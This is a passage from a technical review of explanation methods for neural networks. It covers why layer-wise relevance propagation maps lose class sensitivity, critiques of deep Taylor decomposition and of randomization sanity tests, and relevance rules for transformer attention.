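The contrastive signals (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.5, but after five layers both are (0.0156, 0, −0.0156) to four decimal places. In a long enough chain of such layers, most contrasts end up as multiples of one pattern, and the class determines only its size and sign. Sixt and colleagues likewise concluded that neither contrastive method resolves the underlying convergence. They expected contrastive excitation maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

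In convolutional layers, the contrast can also change the relative strength of different regions, which is enough to explain many of the successes. Gu and colleagues showed that contrastive LRP separates zebras from elephants even in images containing whole herds. Because the two animals are in different places, the method only has to brighten one region of the heatmap and darken another.

The pointing tests of Zhang and colleagues support this reading. They counted a hit if the highest point of a map lay on an object of the named class, and they singled out difficult images, where the object was small and another class was present. On these images, the contrast raised pointing accuracy with GoogLeNet from 60.4% to 72.3% in one collection of photographs and from 37.1% to 48.3% in another. Without the contrast, excitation backpropagation did about as well as the plain gradient. But when the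 task was to draw a box around the main object, the contrast raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object.

Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch at the highest point of each map and measured how far the true class's activation dropped. On VGG-16 the average drop was 0.371 for LRP and up to 0.391 for its contrastive versions, but 0.448 for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change with the chosen class. Most of these photographs show one main object, so the result gives little evidence about class sensitivity.

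The same paper includes a better test, on single neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. For a picture of a toyshop, LRP gave eight active neurons almost identical maps, while the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. Covering the patch marked by a neuron's contrastive map often lowered that neuron's activation more than it lowered the others', so in this test the contrast did recover a difference that the network computes.

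They blamed the failure of plain LRP on the pattern of active neurons and pooling switches, which is the same whichever class is explained. That pattern determines which neurons can receive relevance, but not how much they receive. The gradient uses the same masks and switches, yet its maps differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues rejected this explanation and attributed the failure to the alignment of the matrices instead.

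### Different rules for different layers

The other repair switches propagation rules partway down the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutions, a combination Lapuschkin and colleagues had used in 2017. Practitioners often use the epsilon rule instead of LRP-0 in the top layers, and the gamma rule instead of the alpha-beta rule below them.

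Each rule makes up for a weakness of the other. Using LRP-0 in every layer is the same as gradient times input and just as noisy, and adding a small epsilon does not help much. In a comparison on VGG-16 and VGG-19, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) found that the epsilon rule did worst, with around 2.5% accuracy when 25% of the pixels remained. The z+ rule gives clean maps, but they are not specific to the class. A composite keeps the signed weights in the layers that compute the classes and uses the z+ rule where the gradient is most erratic.

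The gamma rule allows a gradual transition. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger gamma, especially in the layers nearest the input, makes the scores more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) set gamma to 0.25 in the first 17 layers of a network and to 0 in the remaining 18. The best split depends on the architecture. *MambaLRP* (2024) tried all eight ways of assigning LRP-0 or gamma to three types of layer in Vision Mamba, an image model built from state-space layers. Using gamma in all three types scored lowest, at 4.196. Using LRP-0 in all three scored 4.684, and using gamma only in the convolutions scored slightly better, at 4.715.

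The matrix argument implies that a composite can change how much relevance each region receives, but not how it is divided among the region's pixels once the z+ rule has converged. Suppose an image has two regions of two pixels each, and the z+ rule in the convolutions has converged to the pattern (0.7, 0.3) in the left region and (0.4, 0.6) in the right. The fully connected layers use LRP-0, so they can send any amounts to the regions, including negative ones. Amounts of 2 and −1 give the map (1.4, 0.6, −0.4, −0.6), and amounts of −1 and 2 give (−0.7, −0.3, 0.8, 1.2). The maps differ, but in both the left pixels are in the ratio 7 to 3, and each region has a single sign. No setting of the top layers can give the two left pixels opposite signs, even if one supports the class and the other counts against it.

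Sixt and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, using composites with alpha set to 1 or 2 in the convolutions. Randomizing the network's weights mostly rescaled coarse regions of the maps and left the fine structure the same. Random backward signals remained distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align when they reached the layers that used the alpha-beta rule. In an example from Sixt and Landgraf, the final convolutional grid is 8 × 8, so the top layers control an 8 × 8 grid of brightness settings.

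Composites can do less on ResNet-50. Its single fully connected layer receives the average of each filter over the last convolutional grid, so it sends the same gradient back to every position. The convolutions below mix the whole grid. In Sixt and colleagues' tests, the composites still converged globally on this network.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), from the group that developed LRP, had already hinted at the problem. It recommended limiting the number of fully connected layers, because relevance otherwise loses its connection to the predicted concept as it propagates backward.

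### Localization on image grids

The best results for LRP come from tests of localization. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In one test, which they took from earlier work, all four show different classes. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

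$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)},$$

where $x_i$ is photograph $i$ and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

Even a faithful map can lose points on this test, because features of one photograph may raise the logit for another's class, for example when the two show different breeds of dog. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a classification head for each. A head has no connection to the other three photographs, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They also placed the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that mark a class wherever it appears. Grad-CAM failed this check because it applies one weight per filter to the whole grid.

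They ran the tests on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 attributions per method and test. LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and its results depended on the architecture and on how the model was formulated. They also found that some methods had looked better only because researchers usually apply them to the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the network down to the pixels. When they compared these methods at the same layer, some of the differences practically vanished.

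A high score on the four-class grid shows class sensitivity, because the map has to shift when a different photograph's class is explained. But the shift can be coarse, since a composite can score perfectly by darkening three quarters of the image, whatever it shows in the remaining quarter. DiFull is even less demanding for backward rules. A rule that passes relevance along connections in proportion to contributions gives none to a photograph with no connection to the head, so even the z+ rule in every layer would pass.

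### Questions about coloured shapes

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark published in 2022 by Arras, Osman and Samek, who co-developed LRP, seemed to contradict the 2020 theorem directly. It consists of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. Each question determines which object the network should use to answer it, so the map can be checked against that object's outline.

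The z+ rule did particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf quote the benchmark paper as finding a "high connection" between the maps and the objects in question. The benchmark paper suggested that the convergence to rank 1 might matter mainly in networks with very many layers. The earlier measurements count against this, because the z+ rule had already converged almost completely in a network with six layers.

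Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with the same kind of model, a relation network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original study. They then drew z+ maps for 1,000 cases. The map did not visibly change when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". Asking a different question about the same picture moved the map to other objects, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full brightness range as when only the answer changed.

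The architecture explains both results. The relation network's convolutions produce an 8 × 8 grid of features. The network forms all 64 × 64 pairs of positions and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair before further processing. The question can therefore change the activations in all later layers, and the z+ matrices contain those activations. Locations that match the question get more relevance because they are more active in the forward pass. The choice of answer enters only at the top of the backward pass, and its influence disappears as relevance propagates toward the input.

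The theorem and the benchmark result are compatible. The benchmark tests whether a map locates the right object, which is the same object whether one explains "cube" or "sphere", so a map can score well without depending on the answer. The evidence about both answers does come from that object, and a good map for "sphere" should also point there. But in the network, the object counts as evidence for one answer and against the other, and the z+ rule's map doesn't show this. Sixt and Landgraf add that if someone altered the final layers so that the model answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not reflect the change.

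### Deep Taylor decomposition reconsidered

Deep Taylor decomposition also offered a theoretical defence of the z+ rule, deriving it from linear approximations around root points. Gu and colleagues objected in 2018 that the derivation treats each neuron's relevance as equal to its activation, which they thought true only at the last layer. Sixt and Landgraf later examined the theory more closely and argued that it can justify almost any relevance map.

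The argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each input lies in a linear region, within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input, but if the root lies outside it, the error has no bound. For example, the neuron $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$. An expansion around $x = 0$, where the output is zero, attributes 0 to the input instead of 2 because the slope there is also zero. The usable root is at $x = 1$, where the active region begins. Montavon and colleagues had required non-positive biases to make the all-zero input a root, and this example meets that requirement.

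In a deep network the linear regions can be very small, because their number may grow exponentially with depth. Expanding one layer at a time was meant to make roots easier to find. Sixt and Landgraf proved that a valid root for a layer's relevance must still lie in the linear region of the part of the network above it, so expanding by layer does not enlarge the permitted area.

What the theory produces then depends on whether the roots move with the input. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ has the relevance $R(a) = c\,(a - \tilde{a})$, where $\tilde{a}$ is the root and $c$ the slope. To continue to the next layer down, the method needs the slope of $R$ itself:

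$$\frac{dR}{da} = c\left(1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}}{da}\right).$$

If the root stays fixed for small changes of the input, this is simply $c$. The slopes of successive layers then multiply as they do in the chain rule, and the result for the whole network is

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f_k(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a root of zero and $R(0) = 0$, this is gradient times input. The roots may still jump from one linear region to the next, so the scores can be as erratic as the gradient, which deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

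If the root moves with the input, the extra term can take any value. At $a = 2$ with $c = 1$, a fixed root of 1 and a moving root of $3a - 5$ both equal 1, so they give the same relevance, 1. But the slope of the relevance is 1 with the fixed root and −2 with the moving one. If the layer below uses the same root in both cases, switching from the fixed root to the moving one multiplies every score there by −2. The theory includes recommended roots but no rule for how they may move, and Sixt and Landgraf concluded that it can therefore support any explanation.

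Requiring the relevance at every root to be zero removes some of this freedom, since a steeper slope then comes with a nearer root. Some freedom remains because a moving root can make one neuron's relevance depend on another neuron. This happens with the z+ rule. For a neuron that computes $a_1 - a_2$ at (3, 2), the root is (2, 2), and it moves whenever $a_2$ does. The first input receives all the relevance, $a_1 - a_2 = 1$. Taken literally, this relevance falls when $a_2$ rises, so the neurons one layer further down that feed $a_2$ should count against the output.

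Montavon and colleagues treated the relevance as $a_1$ times a constant, here 1/3, but the factor depends on $a_2$ and would be about 0.03 if $a_2$ were 2.9. This simplification removes the negative weight from the rest of the backward pass, along with the signs that could have preserved the later layers' influence. Sixt and Landgraf objected that no such constant can hold for all inputs, and that nothing in the method keeps the root points within the region where it might hold approximately.

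They checked where the roots fall in a small random network with three layers of ten neurons each and the non-positive biases that the theory requires. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the roots. The two should always agree, but none of the four rules they tested achieved this. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, they agreed for 38.70% of the roots. The share of roots in the same region as the input may be even lower, because separate regions can have the same gradient. In another 13.85% of comparisons for that rule, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the root could not explain the output.

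The experiment was meant to refute a general claim, and an untrained network of this size is enough for that. It does not measure how large the errors are in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expected deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. Smooth activation functions would avoid the boundaries between regions, but each layer would then add higher-order derivatives to the expansion.

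The critique removes a reason to trust the z+ rule but doesn't show that every LRP map is wrong. LRP-0 needs no Taylor argument, and a composite can be useful if a coarse answer is enough. But the theory gives no basis for choosing between the rules, so the case for any particular one depends on experiments. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a 2019 overview by LRP's developers advised users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best.

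## What randomization tests can and cannot show, 2021 to 2026

The theory behind relevance propagation cannot determine which rule to use, so researchers choose by experiment. Many relied on the cascading randomization test of 2018, which does not need a correct attribution map for comparison. From 2021, several groups examined the test itself and found that its results vary with the images, the network and the similarity measure. Some argued that a good attribution map should stay partly the same when the network's weights are randomized.

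### When the task decides the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images used in these tests. An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network has to use the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so even a good method could give both networks similar maps. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may have the same effect.

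In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test covers only ordinary tasks, for which the difference may be small whatever the method.

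They then built tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits, and the network had to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape, if any, both to 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label.

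In these examples, guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed the test. For the pictures of an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to the network fine-tuned on the task. They highlighted both pictures when applied to a random network or to a pretrained network without the fine-tuning.

Although these are example maps and not measured similarities, they show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. They don't establish that it depends on the later layers, because the digit experiments by Yona and Greenfeld compared fully trained networks with fully random ones, and guided maps were already known to change with the early layers. A network's early filters may learn to ignore rectangles, and a guided map would then leave them out. To test the later layers alone, researchers could train two classifiers, one for digits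 and one for shapes, on top of the same fixed convolutional layers.

Test results also depend on the network. According to Binder and colleagues, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in 2021 that the same method can perform very differently when the network and the task change. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three networks that locate and name objects. They rated the maps for 15 detections by eye on six criteria, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD512 and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 in the same order.

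Network structure explains some of this variation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation removes no negative signals and behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided maps. The pattern shifted across the image, but the maps still scored as similar on SSIM.

### A reversed ranking

Binder and colleagues asked whether the methods that do best under randomization also find the pixels that matter most to the output. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each attribution map, they selected the 30 regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image, and tracked how much the probability of the correct class fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so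 the altered image looks more natural than one with randomly coloured patches.

In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had scored well below these three methods under cascading randomization. In the supplement to their paper, Binder and colleagues repeated the occlusion test on 4,000 more ImageNet images and on 5,000 images from COCO, where one photograph can have several labels. The LRP variants again outperformed the gradient methods.

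The two tests may disagree because they measure different properties. A map that ignores the class can still score well on an occlusion test if the photograph shows one main object, as PatternAttribution's results had suggested. For COCO, Binder and colleagues explained only the label with the highest score. A test of class sensitivity would explain a second object in the same picture and measure how far that object's score falls.

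The occlusion result also doesn't specifically support the z+ rule, because one of the LRP variants kept some negative relevance. It set beta separately for each neuron, according to the balance of the neuron's positive and negative inputs.

### Why similarity scores reward noise

Binder and colleagues looked for the cause of the disagreement first in the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, or matching patches of them, SSIM is

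$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = m(A, B) \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where var stands for a variance, cov for the covariance, which measures how far the two maps vary together, and $c$ for a small constant. The factor $m(A, B)$ compares the maps' means. It is 1 if they are equal and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The covariance appears only in the second factor. If it cannot be negative, the smallest possible absolute value occurs when it is zero, and that value is at most

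$$\frac{c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}.$$

Two maps of unrelated random numbers have zero covariance, so a method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get an excellent score.

Noise can also hide a lack of sensitivity. Suppose one method's map consists of a pattern with variance 1 and noise with variance 3, and randomizing the network replaces the noise but leaves the pattern unchanged. The covariance is 1 and each map has a variance of 4, so if the means are equal and the constant is negligible, SSIM is 2/8 = 0.25. A second method's map has no noise, and randomization replaces half of its pattern. With a covariance of 0.5 and variances of 1, its SSIM is 0.5. The test therefore ranks the first method as more sensitive, although its pattern did not change.

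Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues proved that noise also gives the best expected result for Spearman correlation, again if negative covariance is excluded. They also considered the mean squared difference between maps scaled to a mean square of 1. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps with a mean of zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

The gradient is deterministic. The same network and image always give the same map, so any change after randomization comes from the new weights. Low similarity between the maps before and after randomization is therefore evidence that the gradient depends on the parameters, but not that this dependence is informative. For this reason, the size of the change cannot be used to rank the gradient against a smoother method.

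### What survives in the forward pass

The second part of the critique is that the randomized network may still compute something close to the original function. The randomized network has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ contains the layers that keep their trained weights and $\theta_R$ the random weights above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization.

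Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping its layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest, with five sets of random weights. They computed the attribution maps with a composite form of LRP. A fish's outline, a golf ball and the contours of fingers stood out before and after randomization, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank. Maps of the total activation at layer 12, which do not depend on the randomized layers, showed much the same structure.

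Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve more. If the layers above them are roughly linear, the output splits into

$$f(x) \approx A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

where $B$ is the part that bypasses the random layer. An attribution method that treats sums linearly then produces a map with a constant part. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map hardly changed. In that case the map was right not to change.

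This argument applies to random layers that a skip connection bypasses. Cascading randomization starts with the logit layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that randomizing only the top layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about 0.001. The network may still respond to the same regions, but its outputs no longer identify the classes.

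The remaining argument holds for any ReLU network. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large one is at least $K$ times every small one. The weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero, so the total contribution of each group is also normal with mean zero. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large group's total is positive, the probability that the small group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

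$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, the bound is $0.5 - \arctan(5)/\pi \approx 0.063$, or about 6%. It rises to 25% if the group of weak activations has 25 times as many members as the other group, because many weak activations can add up. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them rather low.

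The condition that the large group's total is positive matters because in half of all draws it is negative, and the small group's total is then usually higher. For the same numbers, the small group's total is larger in absolute value in at most about 13% of draws. Strongly active features therefore tend to keep a strong influence after randomization, but the new weights are as likely to make them lower the output as raise it.

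Binder and colleagues proved that, of two positive contributions to a neuron, the larger one receives a score at least as large in absolute value. The proof applies to gradient times input, Shapley values and the alpha-beta form of LRP. It implies that regions with strong activations should dominate the map before and after randomization. However, it covers only a single neuron, and for whole networks they relied on examples such as the fish and the golf ball. A signed map can also still change considerably, because the proof concerns only the size of the scores. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it compares absolute values.

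### Whether the critique answers the rank-1 theorem

These arguments undermine rankings of methods by similarity score, but they do not address the rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues. Binder and colleagues cite that paper only for its advice to discard methods that fail the randomization test.

The theorem concerns products of matrices and does not involve SSIM. The cosine measurements that support it used the trained weights unchanged and varied only the backward signal, so they involved no randomized network in which part of the old function could survive. Noise cannot explain the results either, because it would have made the vectors less alike, and under the z+ rule they became almost identical.

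The arguments about the forward pass limit how much a correct map should change, but they do not justify a map that cannot change. In the two-class network from the first section, with $f_A = h_1$ and $f_B = 3h_2$, both inputs activate their hidden neurons. Exchanging the rows of the last weight matrix moves all the evidence for class B from the second input to the first, so the map for class B should change too, and no skip connection or unresponsive feature justifies keeping the old one.

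Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, that changing the parameters should change the prediction and therefore the explanation. They also accept the similarity score as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization has any effect, but they object to using it to decide which method is better.

Even a yes-or-no check requires deciding which layers to randomize and how small a change counts as no change. For example, choosing another class changed the z+ maps that Sixt and colleagues compared, but by far too little to see.

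Binder and colleagues prefer occlusion partly because it examines a trained network as it is, whereas randomization tests examine partly random networks that nobody would deploy. They acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its result depends on what replaces the hidden regions.

### Repaired randomization tests

Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing from the first layer upward, which destroys the strongly active features at the start. Hedström and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy dropped to chance as quickly as in the usual top-down order, but all the maps changed more. Maps from the z+ rule and guided backpropagation, which had hardly changed under top-down randomization, changed clearly.

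Randomizing in the reverse order, from the first layer upward, cannot by itself test whether a map is sensitive to later layers. New weights in the first layer change the pattern that z+ maps converge to, so the map changes even if the last layer has no influence on it. This order can still expose a method that ignores the network, as an edge detector does.

Hedström and colleagues also proposed two new tests. Smooth MPRT, named after the model parameter randomization test, reduces noise before comparing the maps. It adds small random disturbances to the image $N$ times, averages the maps from the original network and those from the randomized one, and compares the two averages:

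$$\hat{q} = \rho\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i \right).$$

Here $e_i$ and $\hat{e}_i$ are the maps for the $i$-th disturbed image, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure (SSIM in the experiments). The results changed little beyond 50 copies.

Similarity rose strongly for the gradient methods and barely changed for the z+ rule and guided backpropagation, as expected from the argument about noise. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by this averaging accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. The averaging also makes plain gradients more like SmoothGrad, so the test partly evaluates a different method from the one people would use.

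The other test, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of scores in bin $i$, and measures how much the entropy rises once the whole network is random:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Explanations of a random network should be less organized, so a faithful method should get a positive score. Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on all the networks and datasets. The random baseline usually ranked near the bottom, as it should, although LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked slightly below it.

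A histogram does not record where the scores are. Exchanging the rows of the two-class network changes the gradient for class B from (0, 3) to (1, 0). Both maps have one score in the lowest bin and one in the highest, so their entropy is the same and the measured change is zero. For the same reason, a map that correctly moved from a dog to a cat could score zero. Efficient MPRT avoids the bias of similarity measures, but it does not measure whether the evidence has moved to the right place.

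Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by disturbing the images and the weights, slightly in some runs and severely in others. A reliable test should give stable results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. In each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, one of the new tests had the highest average reliability. The margin over the original test ranged from 0.001 on VGG-16 to 0.140 on MNIST, and no test came close to the maximum score of 1. Greater consistency does not guarantee that a test measures the right property.

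Hedström and colleagues also observed that the output of every method they tested, including the z+ rule, changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all of them pass the yes-or-no check. They pass because the randomization reached the early layers.

### Randomization beside faithfulness in recent evaluations

Recent studies have taken up the critique by Binder and colleagues unevenly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Pure noise would score almost perfectly on this measure, while a map whose signs all reversed would get the worst possible score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the critique but keeps Spearman correlation on absolute values. That measure also rewards noise,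 and discarding the signs had made integrated gradients look insensitive in 2018.

High similarity after randomizing only the top layers is harder to dismiss, because noise can only lower the similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports this for a new relevance method, SplitLRP. After the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomized, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, and the correlation between their edge directions was about 0.99. Sensitivity to randomization varied with the layer at which the method splits the network. The unchanged activations in the lower layers would explain some similarity, but probably not a nearly identical ranking of the pixels.

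Faithfulness tests are not a neutral standard for settling such cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that several of these tests rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that Poppi and colleagues used to outscore the best methods on existing faithfulness metrics. Random noise similarly does well on a randomization test.

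*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three choices that affect the outcome of tests that alter regions of an image: the size of the regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) point out that curves from deletion tests are not directly comparable between networks whose probabilities are calibrated differently, so they rescale each curve by its own highest and lowest values.

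Dembinsky and colleagues still list randomization among the measures of fidelity, which suggests that randomization and occlusion measure the same property. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, asks researchers to report a randomization check and at least one faithfulness metric as separate items. It also warns against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a largely insensitive method alone. For the randomization check, however, it accepts a test that randomizes the training data instead of the weights. Retraining on such data can change every layer of the network, so a method could meet the requirement without depending on the layers nearest the output.

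## Relevance rules for transformers, 2022 to 2026

The convergence results for relevance propagation come from convolutional and fully connected networks. Transformers, which are used in language models and many recent image classifiers, also multiply activations by one another and rescale them. The original relevance rules don't cover either operation. The rules researchers have proposed since 2022 differ in where they send relevance and in how many negative numbers they keep in the backward pass.

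### Three operations that break conservation

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its result to these vectors, and the running sums are called the residual stream. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens.

To update token $j$, an attention head compares the token's query $q_j$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$. It turns the comparisons into weights and averages the tokens' values $v_i$:

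$$Z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{Z_{ji'}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i.$$

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the tokens' vectors, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The middle step, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Its inputs $Z_{ji}$ are the attention logits, which are separate from the class logits at the end of the network. Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation.

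In a ReLU network, LRP-0 assigns each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, $R = a\, \partial f / \partial a$. Applying the same formula to a transformer breaks conservation in three places. The first is any product of two activations. For $y = av$, both $a\, \partial y/\partial a$ and $v\, \partial y/\partial v$ equal $av$, so the two factors together receive relevance equal to twice the output.

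The softmax also changes the total relevance. Adding the same number to all attention logits leaves the weights unchanged, so logits that are all equal receive a total relevance of zero, however much the weights had.

Normalization makes the input shares add up to zero. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives of the first output are 0.128 and −0.096, and multiplying them by the inputs gives shares of 0.384 and −0.384. These cancel because doubling the whole vector would not change the output. If a model normalizes its vectors just before computing the class logits, the shares at that point therefore always add up to zero, apart from the effect of a small constant that programs add to the denominator.

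*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. Earlier attempts had applied the standard relevance rules to attention, but according to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), these attempts could become numerically unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance in matrix products.

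### Two ways through an attention head

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalization factors as constants. An attention head is then a linear function of the values, and LRP-0 applies to it directly. With $p$ for the position of an entry within a vector, the values receive

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}},$$

and the queries and keys receive nothing. In the normalization example, the first output becomes $x_1/5$, so $x_1$ receives the whole 0.6. Both steps conserve relevance. The resulting map explains the network with its attention pattern taken as given, and cannot show why a head attended to one token instead of another.

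Achtibat and colleagues objected that leaving operations out does not solve the problem of attributing them. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Leaving out the small constants that stabilize the denominators, the weights and values receive

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}}.$$

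The relevance of the weights then passes through a linear approximation of the softmax,

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji} \Big( R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}} \Big),$$

and the product rule divides the result between queries and keys.

Without the stabilizing constants, these formulas give gradient times input, with the backward signal halved at every product because gradient times input would otherwise count the product twice. The values lie behind one product and receive half of their gradient-times-input score, while the queries and keys lie behind two and receive a quarter. At the softmax, a constant term absorbs the relevance that the linear approximation cannot assign to the attention logits, as a bias does under LRP-0, so the token scores need not add up to the output.

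An attention head with two tokens shows how the rules differ. Suppose the attention logits are 2.1 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are the single numbers 4 and 8. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Suppose also that the keys and values are computed from their tokens without bias terms, and that the query comes from elsewhere in the network.

With constant weights, the tokens receive 3 and 2. AttnLRP first gives the values half of these amounts, 1.5 and 1, and gives the weights the same. The softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into 2.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.788 for the first attention logit and 1 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5) = 0.375 for the second. Half of each goes to the token's key and the other half to the query:

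| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.425 | 2.750 | −0.825 | 3.350 |
| Constant weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.106 | 1.188 | −0.206 | 2.088 |
| Masking one token | −3 | 1 | | |

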